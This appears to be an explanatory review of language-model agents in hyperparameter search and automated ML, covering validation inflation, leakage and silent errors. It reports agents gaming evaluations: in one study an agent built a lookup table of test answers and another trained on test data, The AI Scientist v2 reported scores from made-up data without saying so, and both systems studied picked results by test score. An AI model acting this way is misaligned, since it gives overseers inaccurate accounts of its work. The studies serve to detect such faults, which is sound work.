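Centaur gives the language model a summary of the search that it would otherwise have to infer. CMA-ES proposes a combination for every trial. On about 30% of trials, the language model receives that proposal along with the mean m, step size σ, covariance matrix C, the five best combinations so far and the last 20 trials, and it can replace the proposal with its own. The Qwen 27B model replaced it every time. CMA-ES then updates m, σ and C from the result, regardless of which one chose the settings.

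In one run, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model changed them to 64 and 131,072, both powers of two, which suit the hardware better. It also raised a learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3 and switched the network to a type of attention that uses less memory. The trial gave the best score of the run so far. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the changes to the model's knowledge of hardware and network design. This explanation is plausible, but it is the researchers' own, because the prompt told the model to return only the settings.

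They also argue that the language model adds something CMA-ES can't find alone, because it produced 6 of the 24 improvements in that run. But it produced that 25% of the improvements from 32% of the trials (88 of 275), so CMA-ES did slightly better per trial. The language model's choices may still have helped by giving CMA-ES more useful results to learn from. Centaur's scores with Qwen 27B also varied much less between runs than those of CMA-ES alone, which ranged from 0.9741 at best to 0.9829 at worst.

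With Opus 4.6, Centaur beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over two standard errors. The result is promising, but with three runs each, the difference could be luck. With the Qwen models, its advantage over TPE was at most 0.0005, which is too small to support the paper's claim that a language model with 0.8 billion parameters is enough to outperform every classical method.

Varying the language model's share of the trials gave a clearer result. When it controlled 80% of them, the average score worsened to 0.9849 with the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 0.9902 with the 27-billion-parameter model, both worse than CMA-ES alone. When the smaller model controlled only 10%, the score was 0.9744, close to the result with Opus 4.6 at 30%. Each of these figures comes from two runs. None of the nine methods replaced the language model's changes with random ones of similar size, so it is unclear how much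 of the gain came from the model's knowledge and how much from occasionally moving the search away from CMA-ES's current centre.

### Default settings and short searches

Language models look strongest at the start of a search, when a classical optimiser has few results to use. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, traced that advantage to the settings each method started from. They compared a language-model advisor, which used Claude Haiku, with classical search on eight tabular classification datasets, with five seeds for each. The advisor began from a fixed default, a random forest with 100 trees and a maximum depth of 16, while the classical methods began from random settings. The table shows the best cross-validation accuracy, in per cent, after a given number of trials.

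| Method | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model advisor | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | – |
| TPE | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Random search | 83.7 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |

The advisor's first score came from the default, before the language model had proposed anything. Its next 11 proposals raised the cross-validation score by 0.4 percentage points but did not improve accuracy on the test set. When Rodrigues and colleagues gave random search the same default, the advisor led by 0.2 points after two trials. The lead had disappeared by the fifth trial, and by the twelfth the advisor was 0.37 points behind.

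On seven of the eight datasets, the choice of method made little difference to test accuracy. On the eighth, vehicle, random search reached 82.4% while the advisor stayed near the default at 73.3%. Extending the advisor's search to 40 trials didn't help, because it kept proposing conventional settings close to its starting point. Ferreira and colleagues' fixed-menu agent also searched narrowly, on a very different task.

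*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. Its 30 tuning tasks come from published research code, and seven of them are in time-series forecasting. Each method starts from a given configuration and gets five trials. A score of 0 means the final trial matches the starting configuration, and 1 means it matches the published result.

| Method | All 30 tasks | Forecasting tasks |
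|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 0.403 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 0.375 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 0.299 |
| TPE | −0.113 | 0.005 |

The two language models did much better overall, though random search was fairly close on forecasting. But the rules put classical search at a disadvantage. Huai and colleagues score the fifth trial instead of the best of the five, so random search is judged on a single random draw. TPE also needs more trials. Rodrigues and colleagues point out that the version in Optuna, a widely used tuning library, draws its first ten trials at random by default. If Huai and colleagues kept that default, TPE chose all five settings at random and never used its earlier results. Huai and colleagues also ran the commercial language models only once per task.

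The benchmark provides some evidence that language models learn from past trials, at least when the prompt lists no more than six of them. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of the intermediate trials from Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052.

### Tests with later language models

Nobody appears to have repeated the autoresearch comparison with a later language model. In the closest work, *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) ran LLAMBO and Centaur with Claude Opus 4.8 on other tasks, using ten seeds. They also introduced Sara, an agent that can consult a Bayesian optimiser before each trial and accept, adjust or reject its proposal. For comparison, they included Ax (a standard Bayesian optimiser) and a method that spreads its trials evenly over the menu.

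The table shows the median gap between each method's best result and the best possible one, so lower is better. The first three tasks involve tuning neural networks, and the language models received a description of each. The last is an artificial function with ten inputs and no description.

| Task | Even spread | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 |
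| Covertype | 10.40 | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 |
| Dionis | 12.52 | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 |
| Ackley, 10 inputs | 19.32 | 4.33 | 17.37 | 11.72 | 4.00 |

Centaur's earlier success didn't carry over. It did worse than Ax on all four tasks and worse than an even spread on two of them. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that it loses time at the start, when CMA-ES runs without the language model. They were testing a competitor to their own system, so an independent repeat would be useful.

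When LLAMBO was given a description of the network, it found good settings early and finished slightly ahead of Ax on two of the three tuning tasks. Without the description, it did little better than an even spread of settings. The language model's advantage came from information about roughly where good settings lie, and a newer model still needed that information to search well. Sara matched or beat Ax on these tasks because it used both the description and the optimiser's calculations.

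For the retailer, this suggests letting the agent use its general knowledge to set the ranges and a reasonable starting point, then call TPE for the 200 trials. Each trial takes only seconds, so having the language model choose each combination would gain little. A more efficient search doesn't make up for the short validation period, though, and may overfit to those 13 summer weeks.

### Gains from changing the architecture

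An agent that writes its own code can rewrite the training procedure as well as choose settings, which may make better use of what a language model knows. In the autoresearch comparison, the same Qwen 27B model scored 0.9814 when it could edit the code and 0.9904 when it could only choose settings (lower is better).

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, makes this case on a much larger scale. Two agents, using Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days to detect collisions in dashcam video. They chose among six pretrained networks for extracting video features, five ways of processing those features over time, and many training settings. Li reports that architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance and hyperparameters only 6%, and concludes that the agents were making real architectural discoveries.

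The 94% figure comes from sorting 838 experiments into 12 groups by architecture and comparing the variation between groups with the variation within them. It depends heavily on which experiments the agents ran. When Li took ten experiments from each of 11 groups, architecture's share of the variation fell to 50%. A large share also shows only that some architectures suit the task much better than others. When Li drew configurations at random for a second collision dataset, without an agent, architecture still explained about 75% of the variation.

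A comparison with other search methods would better show what the agents contributed. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks collisions above other clips, was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search from scratch. This suggests that the agents found good regions of the search space faster. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the 0.9245 Li reports as the best validation result of the whole campaign. TPE reached 0.987 after 50 experiments, but Li let it choose only from configurations the agents had already produced, so the study doesn't show how it would have done on the full search space.

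Li credits the agents' success partly to their ability to reason about designs, for example that features from a network trained on video should suit a video task. The study doesn't test whether such reasons guided the choices or explained the results. This matters because the software was faulty. For much of the campaign, it ignored the agents' choice of loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and always averaged the features over time, whatever the configuration specified. Even a plausible explanation that credited a good score to either setting during that period would have been wrong.

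Chi and colleagues provide more recent evidence on how often agents go beyond tuning. They gave GPT-5.6, Claude 5 and Kimi K3 systems four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted only things such as hyperparameters, model capacity or training time, and 122 changed the learning procedure. The first group averaged 0.126 and the second 0.226, on a scale where 0.1 matches the original algorithm and 1 is the best possible result. Stronger systems may be more willing to change the procedure, so some of the difference may come from the systems rather than the changes. The scores also compare submissions with the original code, so they don't show whether TPE could have matched the gains by tuning alone.

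### LLM-AutoOpt for forecasting

*A Meta-Knowledge-Augmented LLM Framework for Hyperparameter Optimization in Time-Series Forecasting* (Saadallah, Andó and Orosz, 2026) is the work closest to the retailer's problem. Its system, LLM-AutoOpt, first runs a Bayesian optimiser. It then gives a language model (Qwen2.5-72B) the best settings found, a description of the forecasting model, and statistics on the series, such as its trend and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. The language model proposes new settings with reasons, the system trains the forecasting model with those settings and returns the error, and the cycle repeats.

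Saadallah and colleagues tested LLM-AutoOpt on six months of weather readings from Jena in Germany, forecasting 40 minutes ahead with one type of neural network. LLM-AutoOpt had a lower error than the Bayesian optimiser, but the design of the test made this almost certain. The language model starts from the optimiser's best result, and the loop stops only when the error falls below that result by a set margin. The paper describes the Bayesian optimiser as failing to reach the target, although the target is by definition better than anything the optimiser found. A fair comparison would have given the optimiser the same number of extra trials.

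Saadallah and colleagues describe a training set with 70% of the readings and a test set with the other 30%, but no separate validation set. If the error returned to the language model came from the test set, the final figure overstates how well the tuned model would forecast new weather.

Saadallah and colleagues also present the system as more interpretable than Bayesian optimisation because it gives reasons for its choices. Their evidence is a side-by-side example of the language model's reasoning with and without the extra information. With it, the reasons refer to the network and the data. In one case, the language model proposes less dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training) because the network is underfitting (fitting even its training data poorly). This reason is more specific than a general remark about earlier errors, but they didn't check whether it was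 true. They could have kept the other new settings, restored the old dropout value and retrained the network to see whether the error rose.

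## When the best validation score does not mark the best model

Classical optimisers and language models end a search in the same way, by keeping the candidate with the best validation score. An unattended agent that then delivers this candidate relies on a short argument:

1. The validation score measures how well a model will perform on new data.
2. This model has the best validation score.
3. Therefore this model will perform best on new data.

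A validation score can misrepresent a model's performance on new data for four reasons. It is based on a limited number of cases, so it depends partly on chance. Information about the held-out answers may have entered training, which is known as leakage. The code that computes the score may be wrong. An agent that uses one validation set for hundreds of trials, each building on the last, may also gradually fit its pipeline to the quirks of that set.

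The agent can also be wrong about which model scored best. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code that agents use to extract a score from a program's output often returns a wrong number or none. It also reports that when agents draw a new random validation split for each candidate, a worse model can score highest because its split happened to contain easy cases.

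### The inflation from picking the highest score

Suppose an agent trains 100 models that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 0.90, and scores them on 900 validation cases. The standard deviation of such a score is √(0.9 × 0.1/900), or 0.01. The score of model i is then

sᵢ = 0.90 + 0.01zᵢ

where zᵢ is a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, roughly following a normal distribution. Each score is right on average. But the agent reports only the highest, and the largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The winner therefore appears to have an accuracy of about 0.925, which is 0.025 better than it is.

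The errors would be independent if every model had its own fresh validation cases. When all the models share one validation set, an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. The error then has two parts:

zᵢ = √ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · uᵢ

In this equation, c is the luck that all the models share, uᵢ is the luck of model i alone, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models. The shared luck moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which model scores highest, and it averages out to zero over many validation sets. Only the individual luck inflates the highest score, by 0.01 × √(1 − ρ) × 2.51 on average. If ρ is 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the inflation halves to about 0.0125. With this correlation and an accuracy of 0.90, one of any two models is right and the other wrong on about 40 of the 900 cases.

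| Equally good models tried | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.019 |

Trying ten times as many models increases the inflation only modestly. The bigger danger is choosing the wrong model. If one of the 100 models is truly better than the rest by 0.01, it gets the best validation score only about 8% of the time when errors are independent, and about a third of the time when they have a correlation of 0.75.

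*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models in realistic projects tend to make similar predictions, and that this similarity limits overfitting. It also cites Schneider, Bischl and Feurer's large reanalysis of hyperparameter searches, which found that overfitting to the validation score was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the tuned settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

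The retailer's agent tried 200 combinations of settings and reduced the trees' average error from 45 units to 41. Suppose the weekly misses have a standard deviation of 30 units, which gives a 13-week average a standard error of 30/√13, or 8.3. Even if the errors of different combinations have a correlation of 0.95, the best of 200 equally good combinations would look about 5 units better than it is. The whole 4-unit improvement could therefore be due to chance, as could the choice between trees and smoothing in the five-fold comparison.

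### Leakage and faulty metrics

A larger validation set reduces noise, but it doesn't fix leakage or a faulty metric. The retailer's three-week sales average is an example of leakage, because the shop won't have it when it places its order. Including it would still make the validation score misleadingly good if the validation set covered 1,300 weeks instead of 13.

Agents can also leak information by downloading it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent, AIRA2, on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent machine-learning research. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of them. When the researchers read the code behind those 11 results, they found no problem with six and had concerns about five.

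The worst case was FinQA, a question-answering task. The agent downloaded the original dataset and built a lookup table of the test answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78. On another language task, in all three runs that beat the published result, the agent had trained on data that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set. In the other three cases, the agent picked a pretrained model whose training data probably included the test problems, or one that had been trained on a nearly identical task.

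In one of the six clean results, a forecasting task on a rideshare dataset, the agent averaged eight neural networks trained from scratch and reduced the mean absolute error from 1.19 to 1.07. In most of the six, as in this one, the agent used no pretrained model or outside data. A shop's private sales file is also safe from this kind of leakage, though a badly built column can still cause leakage.

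Hambardzumyan and colleagues give a real example of a faulty metric, from an agent's work on a competition to predict which of two chatbots a user would prefer, or whether the user would call it a tie. Predictions were scored by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and equals 0 for perfect ones. The agent's code stored the true outcomes as text ("winner_model_a") but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned 0.0 whatever the model predicted, without an error message. The search treated this as a perfect score that no later candidate could beat, so an ordinary model would have stayed on top however long the search continued.

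Some developers now build leakage checks into their agents. MLE-STAR, which *ScienceFlow* (2026) lists among recent machine-learning agents, has an explicit leakage checker. Such a checker might well catch the retailer's three-week average, but the mismatched labels would fall outside its scope because no information leaked.

### The gap on MLE-bench

The generalisation gap is the difference between the score that guided a search and the score on data that the search never used. Researchers have measured its effect using MLE-bench, a set of past public prediction contests from the website Kaggle. An agent wins a medal if its test score would have placed it high enough among the human entrants. The agent can't see its test score, so it has to use a validation score to guide its search and choose its entry.

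*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of running this search. According to a later paper by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, the study found that choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. This means the agents had often already built a medal-winning model but submitted another one. For comparison, the study's best combination of search method and editing steps raised the medal rate on an easier part of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%.

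The 9 to 13 points overstate what a better choice could gain in practice. Choosing by test score favors candidates that were lucky on the test set as well as those that are better, and medals are based on scores from the same test set. This would raise the medal rate even if all the candidates were equally good.

AIRA2 was an attempt to close the gap. It runs a population of candidate pipelines on eight graphics processors, with agents improving or combining the better ones. The part that bears on the gap is a procedure called hidden consistent evaluation:

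- Before the search starts, the system divides the labelled data once, at random, into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final model. Every candidate gets the same split.
- The agents see only the training labels. A separate program scores each candidate on the search set and returns just the score.
- When the search ends, the system chooses the final model by its score on the last 10%, which played no part in the search.

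Hambardzumyan and colleagues then ran the system without this procedure, so the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores. The table shows the system's average percentile rank among human entrants on 30 competitions when it ran on Gemini 3.0 Pro. The standard errors are about four points.

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and consistent | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
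| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With self-reported scores, another 48 hours of searching brought no improvement. The paper's text gives the benefit of the procedure as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. These figures are slightly smaller than the differences in the table, but the effect is large either way.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame the gap on unreliable evaluation, meaning lucky data splits and bugs like the log-loss of 0.0. Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting. The main evidence for the new explanation is that test performance kept rising even when the final model was chosen by its score on the search set, which the agents had been optimising against. Choosing by the untouched 10% instead made little difference. The system's choice was still about four percentile points below the best choice in hindsight.

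The inflation formula helps explain why it works to score every candidate on the same fixed split. Sharing a split makes the candidates' errors correlated, so more of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. If each candidate has its own split, the errors are closer to independent, and luck has more influence on which one wins.

But the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem was noise. The procedure fixes the split, hides the labels and moves the scoring to a separate program, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues didn't test these changes separately. A bug that returns a perfect score needs a different remedy from an unlucky sample. Rising test performance doesn't rule out overfitting, because a search can find better models while its validation scores become more inflated. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing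 time.

### Why reusing a validation set may do little harm

The inflation formula applies to a fixed group of models. An agent that reads each score before designing its next model could in theory cause much more inflation by fitting its models to quirks of the validation set. Yet Bertran and colleagues point out that this has rarely happened in machine learning. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little sign of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboard. When other researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image collections, accuracy fell, but the improvements made on the old test sets largely carried over.

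Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies avoid overfitting because they can be described briefly. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but its final strategy often consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a batch size. There are relatively few short descriptions, which limits how closely any of them can match the quirks of one validation set.

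The mathematics starts with a single model chosen in advance. If each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1 and there are n independent validation cases, the probability that the model's average loss on those cases differs from its true loss by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). Now suppose the agent must end up with one of M models, each fixed by a description on a list that was complete before anyone looked at the validation data. The probability that any of the M differs by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting that equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

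ε = √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

The bound remains valid however much the agent adapts to the scores, because it holds for all M models at once. M appears only inside a logarithm, so the margin widens slowly as the list of possible strategies grows.

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, including census records, images and text, with Claude Opus as the agent. One agent, the "explorer", improved a model over up to several hundred trials, seeing only the model's validation scores. Another agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the model from the prompt and the training data alone. Its validation score was within 5% of the explorer's, or better, at 38 of 41 points where the explorer had set a new record. With an empty prompt, the fresh agent only matched the explorer's first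 attempt, so its better results did depend on the strategy in the prompt.

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, it did as well as or slightly better than explorers that saw the full scores. This version also allows a much tighter bound, because the number of possible sequences of 50 yes-or-no answers with at most seven improvements is limited. With 5,000 validation cases, the formula gives a margin of 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy actually differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

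Bertran and colleagues also checked that compression fails when it should. They gave explorers the validation data itself and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 record-setting points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Agents working from a 128-token prompt reproduced none of these 38 results but 58 of the other 64.

This is good evidence that ordinary searches can leave a large validation set usable, but the compression test is too coarse to detect the inflation derived above. If the explorer's accuracy is 90%, a 5% tolerance allows a difference of 4.5 points, whereas picking the best of 100 models inflated the score by at most 2.5 points. The bound for short prompts is also very loose, as Bertran and colleagues acknowledge. The margin is about 20 points for a 32-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens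 and 5,000 validation cases. The comparison with fresh data is more convincing because it measures the gap directly.

The setting was also favourable. In the main experiments, a separate program scored every model, and the agents never handled the validation cases, much as in AIRA2. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 cases, whereas the retailer has 13 weeks, for which the same formula gives a margin of about 47 points on the first model. Sales in neighbouring weeks are not independent either, and the formula assumes that new data come from the same source as the old.

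### When the new cases differ

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents' products perform on new cases that may differ from those the agents could test. Its 26 long engineering tasks include designing an aircraft, speeding up a database and training a small language model. The agents get some example cases to work with, and a separate program scores the final product on hidden ones. For 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues also scored the final product on the example cases. These 21 exclude the four forecasting tasks, where the product is itself the forecast for the hidden cases, so the results apply to forecasting only by analogy.

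Across 14 recent models, scores were 18 points higher on the example cases than on the hidden ones, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution's score and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable score. The gap averaged 10.6 points on the nine tasks where both sets of cases came from the same source, and it was at most 3.1 points on five of them. It averaged 23.8 points on tasks where the hidden cases differed by design. One of these tasks was to detect faults in machine bearings, using a method that had to work on machines the agent had no data for. Every agent's final product scored perfectly on the available machines, so those scores could not be used to rank the products.

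Higher scores on the example cases usually went with better products. From eight attempts by the same model at the same task, Cole and colleagues picked the one with the best example score. Its hidden score was on average 6.4 points higher than that of a randomly chosen attempt, about half the gain a perfect choice would have given. The example score was therefore fairly useful for choosing which attempt to submit, but it was a poor predictor of how well that attempt would perform. It was also less useful for choosing on tasks where the example scores were most inflated.

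When Cole and colleagues asked each model to predict its scores on hidden cases, the predictions were 21 points too high on average. The models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points between their scores on example and hidden cases.

More checking didn't help either. Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two tasks another hour, and told some agents to test every change against the current version and keep the original if nothing was better. These agents resubmitted their work unchanged more often than the others (18% of the time, compared with 3%), but they scored no higher. In nearly nine out of ten runs that got worse during the extra hour, the score on the example cases had stayed the same or risen. Likewise, if the retailer's agent reran its validation on July to September, it would confirm its choice but learn nothing about December.

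### Letting test results decide what to report

A test set should expose an inflated validation score, but only if the agent doesn't use it until every choice is final. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined whether two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, meet this condition. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write a research paper about the results.

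Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the language models could not have seen it in training. Each case is a sequence of symbols, each with a shape (such as a triangle or square) and a colour. A hidden rule determines whether the sequence is accepted or rejected, and it combines several conditions, for example that there must be exactly three triangles and the fourth symbol must be red. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. The researchers looked for four faults.

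**Choosing easy benchmarks.** Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each had to pick four of 20 datasets, knowing only a disguised name and the best previous score for each dataset. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices. When the researchers removed the previous scores, that share fell to 18%, close to the 20% expected from an even spread over the five difficulty levels.

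To check whether the systems trained on test data, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that hadn't seen those labels should score no more than about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen them. The researchers found no training on test data in 20 runs of each system. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above the limit in five runs, including three of 100%, because it had tested on a subset of the data or on data it had made up. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention the substitution.

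To test whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 would report only the more flattering metric, researchers gave them a task with two equally valid accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. The researchers altered the test labels to make one measure look worse. Neither system consistently chose the better-looking result. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when its score was the worse of the two. When the instructions listed the colour measure first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used its own measures instead.

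**Selecting results by test score.** In both systems, a language model that can see the test results chooses which of several experiments to continue with or report. Luo and colleagues gave the model five experiments whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. Then they reversed only the test scores. A model that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times. The table shows how often the model chose the experiment with the best or worst training and validation scores, in 200 trials per condition.

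| System | Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The test scores clearly influenced both systems, though they influenced The AI Scientist v2 much more. A complete reversal is artificial, and a judge might reasonably distrust a model that does well in validation and badly on the test. But once the test score has helped to choose the model, even without any training on the test data, it is subject to the same inflation as a validation score, and the system has no unbiased estimate of performance left to report.

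A reader of the final paper would have little chance of noticing these faults. Luo and colleagues gave a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault, and asked it to identify those that did. It was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74.0% of the time when also given the trace logs and code. The improvement was largest for leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%.

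The leakage result partly reflects how the researchers built the test. Neither system had leaked test data, so the researchers inserted the fault by editing the code and logs of finished projects. If they left the papers unchanged, the text could not have revealed the fault. The results for selection by test score, where accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.0%, are a better guide to faults that the systems produce themselves.

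Even with the logs and code, the auditor missed 22% of the faults and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, the auditor would flag about 35 of every 100. Only about 8 of those would be faulty, and someone would still have to read the logs to find out which.

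## Code that runs and answers that are wrong

A silent error is a wrong result that an agent delivers without any sign of failure. One example is the scoring code that gave every chatbot-preference model a perfect log-loss of 0.0. Zhou and colleagues also count incomplete results as silent errors, such as when a run times out without useful output and the agent reports no problem.

The table sets a silent error beside other ways in which the retailer's forecast could disappoint.

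| Outcome | Example | What the manager receives |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The script can't read the dates and stops | An error message |
| Weak model | The forecasts miss by 60 units a week, and the report gives that figure | An accurate account of a poor forecast |
| Defensible choice | The agent replaces the zeros in weeks 61 to 63 with an average, where another analyst would drop those weeks | A normal report |
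| Silent error | The agent counts returned items as sales | A normal report |

The manager can't tell from the report whether the agent made a defensible choice or a silent error. A choice is defensible if at least one reasonable reading of her request allows it.

Suppose customers buy 320 units in a week and return 20. An agent could record 320 if returned goods can't go back on the shelf, or 300 if they can. A total of 340 is wrong in either case, because it counts each return as another sale. Validation won't expose the mistake, because the validation weeks contain it too. A model can predict the inflated totals accurately and still lead the shop to order too much.

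Missing weeks are less clear-cut. Suppose the shop was closed in weeks 61 to 63, so the file has no rows for them, and the agent inserts zeros because its software needs one value per week. The zeros are accurate sales figures, but they are an error for the manager, who is ordering stock and needs to estimate demand. If the shop normally sells 300 units in each of those weeks, the three-year average falls to 200, and a model that relies on that average will forecast too little demand for next March.

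The promotion column is even harder to judge, because the file and the code don't show whether using it was a mistake. If she plans promotions two months ahead, the agent can use the column in a forecast four weeks ahead. But if staff fill it in after each week ends, using it is leakage, as with the three-week sales average.

### Repairing code until it runs

When a script crashes, an agent reads the error message, edits the code and tries again. This is useful, but it also removes the failures that would have made a person look at the work, and it doesn't correct wrong assumptions that never cause a crash.

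Fixing a crash can even create a silent error. Suppose the manager supplies raw till records instead of weekly totals, and the till records a return of three items as "3R". The script crashes when converting this to a number. The agent strips out the letters, the script runs, and every return counts as a sale. An analyst who saw the crash would probably have asked what the R meant.

Suppose that out of 100 runs, 30 crash and 20 finish with a silent error. Without repairs, the manager gets 70 results, 20 of them wrong, and 30 crashes that warn her about the data. If the agent gets all 30 crashed scripts running, but in ten of them removes only the error message and leaves the underlying mistake, she gets 100 results, 30 of them wrong, and no warnings.

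In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman give an example in which a small difference in how an agent reads a file can determine whether it delivers nothing or a wrong answer. The agent has to calculate monthly returns for the S&P 500 share index from a file that lists all the member companies for each date in a single string. If it expects a column for each company, it may rewrite its code until it runs out of attempts and delivers nothing. If it keeps only the first company in each string, it delivers a normal-looking table that tracks one share rather than the index.

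Error messages are also a poor guide to causes. Zhou and colleagues point out that the visible error often results from a mistake several steps earlier. In *DSAEval*, agents often responded to a crash with local edits that left its cause in place, and the script failed again. The agent in the till example also made a local edit that left the cause in place, but its script then ran.

As early as 2024, *Benchmarking Data Science Agents* warned that an agent could change data without the user's knowledge or produce an analysis that looked correct but wasn't. Its evaluation software checked for unwanted changes.

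### Checking choices against evidence

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how often silent errors occur and built a system to reduce them. They compared it mainly with DS-STAR, an agent that already verifies its work repeatedly as it goes, using 1,054 tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of these it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. They audited only runs that scored zero, so they would have missed silent errors in answers that earned partial credit.

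In one example, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, so the software paired each row of one table with every row of the other and produced a neat table of 25 rows, most of them meaningless.

Yan and colleagues' system, RADAR, tries to catch such mistakes by comparing each operation with what the agent has already observed in the data:

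1. RADAR first profiles the files. For each table or sheet, it records the location, the columns and some typical values, and whether it inspected everything or only a part.
2. A language model lists the information needed to answer the user's question. A keyword search ranks the files, the language model picks the relevant ones, and RADAR retrieves matching rows and passages. It attaches their locations and a note of what it left out.
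3. The agent then works through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, listing a column's values or running a database query. It has to state the inputs and settings each time. RADAR stores these with the result, including details such as the number of rows.
4. Before a query runs, RADAR compares it with the stored observations. It can reject a query that names a column that doesn't exist, filters for a value the column doesn't contain, or merges two tables without a pairing rule. The agent receives the conflicting evidence and revises the query.
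5. After a query runs, RADAR looks for suspicious results. If a filter returns no rows, for example, it shows the agent the values in the column. An empty result can be right, so the agent decides what to do.
6. Before accepting the final answer, RADAR checks that it has the required type and includes any required files.

RADAR rejects a filter value only if it has seen every value in the column. Let d be the number of distinct values in the column, L the list of values that the agent's inspection returned, and τ the longest list that RADAR will use. The list is complete when

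0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

where set(L) is the list without duplicates. If the complete list is "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States". If the agent has seen only the first few rows, RADAR skips the check and lets the query run, because "United States" might appear further down.

The table compares the two systems, both using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yan and colleagues give each type of error as a percentage of delivered results, and the approximate counts are calculated from those percentages.

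| Result | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, total | 405 | 289 |
| Wrong scope or selection | about 171 | about 161 |
| Wrong transformation | about 120 | about 38 |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output or made-up data | about 114 | about 90 |

RADAR prevented about two-thirds of the transformation errors, which include bad merges, but hardly any of the scope or selection errors. Scope and selection errors make up more than half of the 289 errors that remained. Catching them requires working out which data the question is about, which RADAR leaves to the language model.

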